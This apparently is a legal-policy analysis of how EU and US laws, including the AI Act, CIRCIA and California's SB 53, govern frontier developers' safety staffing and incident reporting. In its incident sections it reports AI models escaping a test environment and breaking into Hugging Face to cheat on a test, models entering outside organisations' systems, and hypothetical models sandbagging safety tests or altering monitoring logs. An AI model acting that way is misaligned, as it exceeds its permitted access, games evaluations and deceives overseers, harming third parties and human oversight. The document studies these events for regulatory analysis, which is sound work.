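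xAI objected to the other two chapters. It accused the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, but accepted the safety chapter. That chapter includes the commitment to define responsibilities and resource them, which is awkward for a company whose owner argued in early 2026 that safety is everyone's job. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the first list, and the September 2026 list still did not include well-known Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

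### Is the Code optional in practice?

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to persuade the Commission that it complies, and the Code is the only detailed account of compliance the Commission has endorsed. Officials will probably compare a non-signatory's alternative plan with the Code. If the plan has no independent risk executive, the company may have to explain why.

The Commission also encourages developers to sign by promising them less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Smaller fines have a basis in the Act, since Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration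 accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Other organisations have also begun to use the Code as a standard. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the policies of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies that had not signed, with Measures 8.1 and 8.2. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code and has sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture. Work like this could turn a voluntary measure into ordinary professional practice, which a regulator could then cite when a company falls short.

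Still, the pressure to sign has limits. Meta has not signed for well over a year, and xAI accepted one chapter and rejected the others. A non-signatory can also defend an unusual arrangement by its results. Suppose a developer has no separate risk executive, but its product teams test thoroughly, outside experts repeat the tests, and the company delays a model when the results are bad. The Commission would struggle to show that this company had failed to assess and mitigate its risks, because Article 55 does not prescribe a management structure.

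The Code is probably becoming an expected standard for work such as testing and reporting, so a company that does much less will find it hard to argue that its approach is adequate. The Code has less influence on staffing. The Commission could treat a tiny risk team as a warning sign, but it would need evidence that the work had suffered before it could penalise a company that hasn't signed the Code.

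### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

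The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second concerned safety and security, independent external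 evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of the second set, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Staffing is not among the reported subjects, though questions about evaluations could easily lead to it. The AI Office could ask who ran a biological test, what their qualifications were and how long they had. Each request must include a warning about possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that claimed to have thirty evaluators when it had three could therefore face a fine for its answer, even though the Act sets no minimum number.

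In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed a report by the German outlet Heise that linked formal requests to incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely solely on what companies told it.

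Virkkunen gave more detail at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and to Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

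These cases may test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. A developer could argue that they fall under the exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market. However, that exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems is plainly operating in those conditions. If the exclusion does apply, the Act's duties would be weakest for the work that catastrophic-risk staff do before release.

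By early December 2026, there were no public reports of the AI Office using these powers to fine a general-purpose model provider or restrict a model. That is not surprising after four months, since investigations start with requests for information.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's employees but wrote that there were too few of them, and that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. They recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster hiring.

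## Which incident-reporting laws reach frontier developers, and does CIRCIA?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will probably cover all five leading developers, but nobody has to report under it yet. Its reporting requirements take effect through a federal rule, and the final version was still under White House review in November 2026. If the final rule resembles the 2024 proposal, developers will have to report serious attacks on their own systems, but usually won't have to report that one of their models is dangerous or has attacked someone else.

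State frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act fill part of that gap, and older laws on data breaches, listed companies and defence contracts apply to some developers. None of these laws requires a company to employ catastrophic-risk staff.

### What CIRCIA requires

President Biden signed CIRCIA in March 2022. Because it is an act of Congress, a later president cannot revoke it, unlike Biden's executive order on AI reporting. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to collect reports of serious cyber incidents from "covered entities" in critical infrastructure, which includes power, water, banking, hospitals and information technology. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), the reports should let CISA send help to victims quickly, look for trends across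 industries and warn other companies.

CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (April 2024), would require a covered entity to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The entity would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was not serious enough to report on its own. It would also have to send updates whenever it learned something substantial, until it told CISA that the incident was over.

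CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors, as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) notes. The proposal's largest special category is 72,000 defence contractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. The White House's list of pending rules, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, shows that the rule arrived for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its contents and effective date were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected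 effective date. Until then, CIRCIA does not require private companies to report incidents, though CISA encourages them to.

### Would the rule cover an AI developer?

CIRCIA's proposed rule would cover an AI developer only if it is in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and either exceeds a size limit or does one of the activities the rule lists. AI is not one of those sectors, and none of the rule's criteria mentions AI.

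The obvious sector for frontier developers is information technology. CISA's account of what belongs in each sector relies on planning documents that predate today's large language models, many of them from 2015. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, those documents did not focus on defining sectors for regulation. Still, a company that sells chatbots and coding tools to businesses would struggle to argue that it is outside the sector, though a laboratory that only does research would have a better case.

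The size limit is the federal government's definition of a small business, which varies by industry. When CISA wrote its proposal, the limit was $47 million in average annual revenue for software publishers and 1,000 employees for most scientific research companies. All five leading developers are well above both. Any company that counts as a large frontier developer under California law has more than ten times the revenue limit for software publishers.

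The size test alone would therefore cover the companies that matter most, but it could miss an unusual start-up. A research company with 300 employees, several billion dollars from investors and nothing for sale could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and still count as a small business.

A small company would still be a covered entity if it met one of the listed criteria. Two of the information-technology criteria fit AI developers fairly well.

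One criterion covers any company that knowingly provides information technology products or services to the federal government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Any of them that still has a federal customer would meet this criterion, whatever its size. A company would also be covered if it had a defence contract that requires incident reports.

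The other criterion applies to companies that sell, license or maintain software with sensitive kinds of access, such as elevated privileges or direct or privileged access to computing resources. A trained model is a file of numbers and has no such access by itself. But developers also sell agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, and a coding agent may be able to run commands and change files on a customer's computer. A developer that sells one probably meets this criterion, though a company that offers only a chatbot on its own website probably doesn't.

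Google and Meta might also qualify for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, since both have interests in undersea communications cables.

### What the final rule could change

CISA may well narrow these tests. In February 2026, it announced public meetings on the rule and asked for advice on "refining the scope and burden" of the proposal, as Mondaq's *CISA Announces Town Halls Seeking Input On CIRCIA Implementation* (2026) reports. More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings in June. The White House review then gives companies another chance to ask for changes, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

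Dropping the size test would narrow the rule the most. The leading developers would probably still be covered because of their federal sales or their agents, but a developer with neither would not be. If CISA also limited the government-supplier criterion, for example to companies that run critical systems, whether a developer is covered could depend on the details of each contract.

CISA is less likely to add AI developers by name. CIRCIA limits the rule to critical infrastructure sectors, and US courts expect a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal the public commented on. The 2024 proposal gave AI companies no reason to expect their own category.

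The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines should survive because Congress wrote them into the statute, but the overlap with other federal rules may shrink. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposal already let a company satisfy CIRCIA by sending a substantially similar report to another federal agency, if CISA had an agreement with that agency, but a report to California would not count.

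### Four incidents under the proposed rule

The proposal defines a cyber incident as something that actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. A failed attempt is therefore not an incident. The incident must also be "substantial", which means that it leads to at least one of four results for the covered entity:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems
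- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business
- unauthorised access to its systems or private information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company.

Theft of an unreleased model's weights is the clearest case. It should count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, because the weights may be the company's most valuable secret. The company would have to report the theft regardless of cause, whether by a dishonest employee or a foreign government. If the thief got in through a cloud provider, the developer would still have to report, and the provider might have to file its own report. The same reasoning doesn't apply to weights the company has already published, since anyone may download them.

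Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. CIRCIA would not require the developer or anyone else to report that finding, however alarming, because nobody has broken into anything and no information is at risk.

In the third case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

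If the proposed rule had been in force, Hugging Face, as the victim of the break-in, would have had the main duty to report, because a covered cyber incident is one that a covered entity *experiences*. It would have had to report within 72 hours if it was a covered entity and its loss of confidentiality or integrity was substantial. If the intruders had reached private files that Hugging Face stored for other companies, those customers might also have had to report, because their information would have been exposed through a compromised host.

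OpenAI's duty is harder to work out. It would have had to report only if its own systems had suffered one of the four results. A lawyer could argue that a test environment lost its integrity when the models inside it got out. OpenAI could reply that no outsider had read or altered its information and that its business had continued normally. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, though CISA might disagree.

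The proposal excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner. This protects security firms hired to attack a client's network. The exclusion would not apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had made no such request.

Relying on the victim to report can also delay identifying who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. A report filed within 72 hours might therefore have described the attack well without naming OpenAI. Hugging Face would have had to send an update once it learned of OpenAI's role, while OpenAI, which had the models and their logs, might not have had to report anything to CISA.

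The same reasoning applies to the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models entered the systems of three outside organisations. Each organisation would have had to consider whether it was a covered entity.

In the last case, a model deceives its developer without breaking into anything. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a safety test so that the company releases it with weaker safeguards. CIRCIA would not require a report, because the model has only given misleading answers through the normal channel. If the model had instead altered the logs that staff use to monitor it, the developer would have lost the integrity of some of its information and would have to decide whether the loss was substantial.

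King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024) explains that if a company ignored the rule, CISA could ask it for information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Attorney General. The company would not face an automatic fine, but the government could suspend or bar it from federal contracts, which may be the most serious threat for a developer that sells to the Defense Department.

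### What developers must tell the states

California's SB 53 covers the behaviour of AI models as well as attacks on computer systems. It requires a developer to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": harm from stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, harmful loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke this. Only the last can qualify before anyone has been harmed. The state's whistleblower rules list almost the same four kinds, but they also count property loss from stolen weights, while the reporting rule requires death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

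A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, five times as long as CIRCIA would allow. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. ZwillGen and a California State Assembly committee analysis explain that the duty applies to frontier developers of any size. Only large ones face civil penalties, as with the ban on false statements.

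SB 53 and CIRCIA differ on two of the four cases. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the company doesn't have to report it to California. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because stolen weights may cause harm months later and the state could use the warning. SB 53 can require a report when a model deceives its developer without any intrusion, but CIRCIA would not.

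A dangerous capability found in testing is not a critical safety incident either. Officials might learn of it from the risk summaries that large developers must produce, but not within 15 days.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near the $1 billion that California's definition of catastrophic risk requires. The remaining ground for reporting would require the model to have used deception. OpenAI said the incident showed that agents could work around technical controls and "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The law's exception for tests probably would not help the company, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But a model that finds a way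 around a barrier has not necessarily deceived the people who built it.

Experts disagree about how to describe such events. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" for the Hugging Face attack. In her view, the attack reflected a faulty reward rather than autonomy, and OpenAI had given the models both the task and the access to do it. A developer could use that argument in court to claim that it never lost control of its model.

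Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. When California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, the grounds he announced were public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

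The Office of Emergency Services must open its reporting channel to the public as well as to developers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The victim of an AI attack could use it without having to prove that the developer was required to report the incident. McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the office will publish annual summaries of the incidents from 2027, with names removed. With so few frontier developers, it may be hard to write a useful summary without revealing who was involved.

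From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require much faster reports, within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger. Their definitions of an incident largely follow California's, and the shorter deadlines don't apply to events outside those definitions. New York's original RAISE Act had a wider definition, which included theft of model weights and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the event provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack might well have qualified, but the legislature replaced that definition when it brought the act closer to California's law.

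SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict. CIRCIA looks like a poor substitute because, although its reporting deadline is much shorter, it would not cover a model that deceives its developer. A company could therefore comply fully with CIRCIA without telling California about such an incident.

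### What developers must tell the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
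- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is easier to meet than California's, because one serious injury is enough, even without stolen weights or a loss of control. But it still requires harm, so a model that deceives its developer and is caught in time has probably not caused a serious incident.

The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods for companies that have signed its safety chapter. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model may have been involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the signatory learns of its model's involvement. It then sends further reports while the incident continues, and a final one within 60 days of resolving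 it.

The Code's five-day category expressly includes theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. So a signatory would have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it could lawfully keep from California. The category also includes cyberattacks, and no other current rule fits as well when a developer's agent breaks into another company. But lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing, and Meta has not signed the Code.

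### How the duties compare

Four older sets of rules can also apply to frontier developers, although they were not written with frontier models in mind. US listed companies must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors on Form 8-K, a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Defence contractors must report incidents that affect military information on their systems. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers significant incidents at companies in certain sectors, including cloud services, search engines and social networks.

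| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force? | Does it reach frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | No; final rule under review in November 2026 | Probably all the leading ones |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Yes | Yes, of any size |
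| New York RAISE Act, amended | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | State authorities | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | State authorities | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes | Providers of systemic-risk models |
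| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, but voluntary | Signatories of the safety chapter |
| SEC Form 8-K | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through the SEC | Yes | Listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet |
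| Defence contracts | Cyber incident affecting military information or critical support | 72 hours | Defense Department | Yes | Those whose contracts include the clause |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Yes | Those that handle personal data under EU rules |
| NIS2 | Significant incident affecting a covered service | 24-hour warning; 72-hour report; final report within a month | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Yes, through national laws | Mainly those with cloud, search or social media businesses |

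The older rules mostly cover incidents affecting a company's own systems and information. If someone stole users' conversations from a developer, the developer might have to report the theft under several of them. If its model attacked a hospital, those rules would usually require the hospital, not the developer, to report. Only the state frontier laws and the EU's AI rules focus on what the model has done.

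The theft of model weights doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. EU data protection authorities accept that a trained model can contain personal data, so stealing one might be a personal data breach. The SEC rule requires a public company to report the theft on Form 8-K if investors would consider it important, which seems likely if the model was central to the company's business. A private developer would have no duty to file.

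ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026) describes a proposed federal contracting rule on incident reporting that the government also hoped to finish in September 2026. The 2023 draft gave technology contractors eight hours to report an incident. The rule could matter more to developers than CIRCIA does, because it would be a condition of selling to the government.

### Does a company need safety staff to report an incident?

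All the reporting duties in the table are grade 5 on the five-grade scale, because they require a report but don't require the company to employ anyone in particular to prepare it. Someone has to investigate, but that person could be an ordinary security engineer or a consultant hired on the day of the incident.

Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a company reporting an incident would have to describe the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker used, the defences in place and its response. It would also have to give the name, title and contact details of the person submitting the report. That person could work for an outside law firm if the company confirmed that it had authorised the firm to report on its behalf. The company would not have to report the size of its security team or the number of people working on catastrophic risk.

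Even if a report revealed a badly understaffed team, officials could do little with it. CIRCIA restricts how governments use information obtained solely through these reports, and generally bars federal and state regulators from basing enforcement against the company on it. The restriction encourages victims to be candid, but it also means regulators could not use CIRCIA to impose staffing standards indirectly.

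Short deadlines give companies a reason to have people ready. A 72-hour deadline can start running on a Friday evening, and someone must then decide whether strange log entries amount to a reportable incident. Law firms advise companies to settle in advance who makes that decision and to rehearse their response to an attack. For most cyber incidents, a security team and a lawyer would be enough. A report about a deceptive model is harder to write because it depends on whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, which a general security engineer may not know how to judge.

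California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, the EU Code's from when it becomes aware of one, and CIRCIA's would run from when it reasonably believes one has occurred. This is a problem because a developer with nobody reading its agents' logs may never discover an incident, and so may never have to report one. A company that invests in monitoring will find more incidents and have to explain them to regulators, while a less careful rival can honestly report none.

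The Hugging Face case suggests this risk is real. OpenAI says it established its models' role after investigating an intrusion that the victim had already found and disclosed. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and then neither company would have had anything to report.

OpenAI's suggested amendment to SB 53 would make developers monitor models during training and evaluation. Much of that work could be automated, with one model monitoring another and flagging unusual behaviour, so the duty would still be grade 5. But people would have to read the alerts and decide which ones mattered, so it would probably create more jobs for catastrophic-risk staff than a shorter reporting deadline would.

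## What could the law do if a developer disbanded its safety team?

As of December 2026, no US or EU law stops a frontier developer from disbanding its catastrophic-risk team. But the company could break the law by closing the team if it had told customers, investors or regulators that the team existed, depending largely on how specific its statements were. OpenAI is a special case because it has made binding promises to two state attorneys general about who oversees safety, though not about how many people work on it.

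### When a safety claim deceives consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to deceive.

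Investigators could check a factual claim such as "Forty specialists test every model before release" against the payroll, but "We are deeply committed to safety" is too vague to prove false. A promise to keep a safety team is harder to classify. Breaking it is not deception in itself, because the company may have meant it at the time. But a company that leaves the promise on its website after closing the team is telling people something that is no longer true. The FTC has brought similar cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

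The company could argue that its customers did not care whether it had a safety team. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have wondered who tests whether it can help make biological weapons. A bank or hospital that gives an AI agent access to its computers has more reason to care. The FTC also presumes that express claims are material to customers.

Only the FTC can sue under section 5, not customers or dismissed researchers. The usual remedy is an order to stop the deception. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering money for consumers. But a company that breaks an FTC order faces up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. These penalties can add up to very large sums, as in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order.

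That settlement also required Facebook to designate compliance officers for its privacy programme. A case about false safety claims could likewise end with an order requiring the developer to appoint someone, which would be a grade 2 staffing duty for that developer alone.

### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC is already investigating what developers have told the public. It opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

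Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios report that the FTC wants marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. Marketing materials matter because a deception case compares a company's claims with the facts. The demands ran to 50 pages, and the FTC later sought testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

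Staffing is not among the reported subjects of the FTC's probe, though documents about a safeguard may show who operated it. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. A major case may be less likely because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

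### State consumer law and the case against OpenAI

State consumer laws work much like section 5, but many allow penalties for a first offence. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek up to $2,500 per violation. People who have lost money or property can also sue, though not for penalties. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). In the suit Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026, its Department of Legal Affairs also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

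Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, they accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. OpenAI replied that it had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving its safeguards. These cases are mainly about harm to individual users, but they may help settle how specific a company's reassurances must be before a court can call them deceptive.

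California's suit of 16 November bears more directly on catastrophic risk. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests were run under strict controls and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, and claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

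OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI's actions since the attack included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

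IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, injunctions, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a developer repeated a false claim about its safety team in enough communications, the penalties could therefore be far larger under this general law than under SB 53.

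An injunction could matter more than money. If California won in court, a judge might order OpenAI to have qualified people watch its most dangerous tests, which it could hardly do without keeping or hiring such people. But courts are usually reluctant to manage a company's staff.

### The claim that OpenAI broke its own framework

The first public test of a framework under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released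 the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous.

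OpenAI clarified the wording of its rule in a safety report released with the model, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have done so earlier. That seems right, because a company that writes its own rule should not get the benefit of the doubt about its meaning, at least when it clarifies the rule on the day it needs to rely on it. But only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

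The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and a description of what it did before release. A similar complaint about staff would be much harder for an outsider to make, since developers do not publish who works on what.

### Misleading investors

Investors have stronger rights than consumers if a false statement costs them money. US securities law bans false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares that a private company sells to raise money. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek penalties, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for wilful fraud. Investors can claim damages if they show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

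The rules are stricter when a company goes public. People who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material false statement in its registration document without proving that it knew the statement was false. Anthropic released its filing for a public offering in October 2026, was aiming to list in November and could raise $100 billion or more, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asianet Newsable. If a developer mentions the size of its safety team in such a filing, its lawyers will check the number carefully.

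Investors would still find it hard to win a case over a disbanded team. The statement "we have forty specialists" is true if the company had forty on the day it published it, and courts disagree about when a company must correct an outdated statement. Investors would also have to show that the closure made the share price fall, and the price might rise instead if investors welcomed the savings.

Vague statements also protect companies from investor suits. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna, who had relied on its statements that it had established compliance policies and expected to keep allocating significant resources to compliance. The court found these statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. A court would probably find the same of a developer's promise of "sufficient resources" for safety.

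### Suing over a contract

A promise becomes a contract when someone gives something in return for it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord made their promises to the public and received nothing in return, so a member of the public would have little chance of successfully suing over a broken promise.

A large customer could require a safety team in its contract. A bank buying AI agents, for example, might require the developer to keep at least 30 catastrophic-risk specialists and give 60 days' notice before cutting any. If the developer broke the promise, the bank could claim damages, but it would struggle to prove a loss while the agents still worked. Courts also rarely order a company to employ people, so the bank would do better to insist on a right to cancel and get a refund.

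A researcher might also have a claim for breach of contract if she joined the company because it promised her team a fifth of its computing power, and the promise was definite enough. But she would be claiming for her own lost career prospects, and the company could settle by paying her.

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued to enforce the company's founding purpose, which he accused it of abandoning. PYMNTS's *California Declines to Back Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that California's Attorney General would not join the case because Musk had not shown that the lawsuit served the public interest. Musk's claims had failed by June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). An ordinary user, who did not co-found OpenAI and has far less money for lawyers, is unlikely to succeed in enforcing its mission.

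### What directors owe the company and the public

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith, even a bad one. Directors who read the arguments, asked some questions and then approved the closure of a safety team would normally be protected from liability.

Directors must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the central risks of the business. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. If an AI developer closed its catastrophic-risk team and nobody else reported to the board on those risks, its directors would be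 in a similar position, though a short quarterly report from the product teams might be enough to protect them.

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Their main obstacle is having to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

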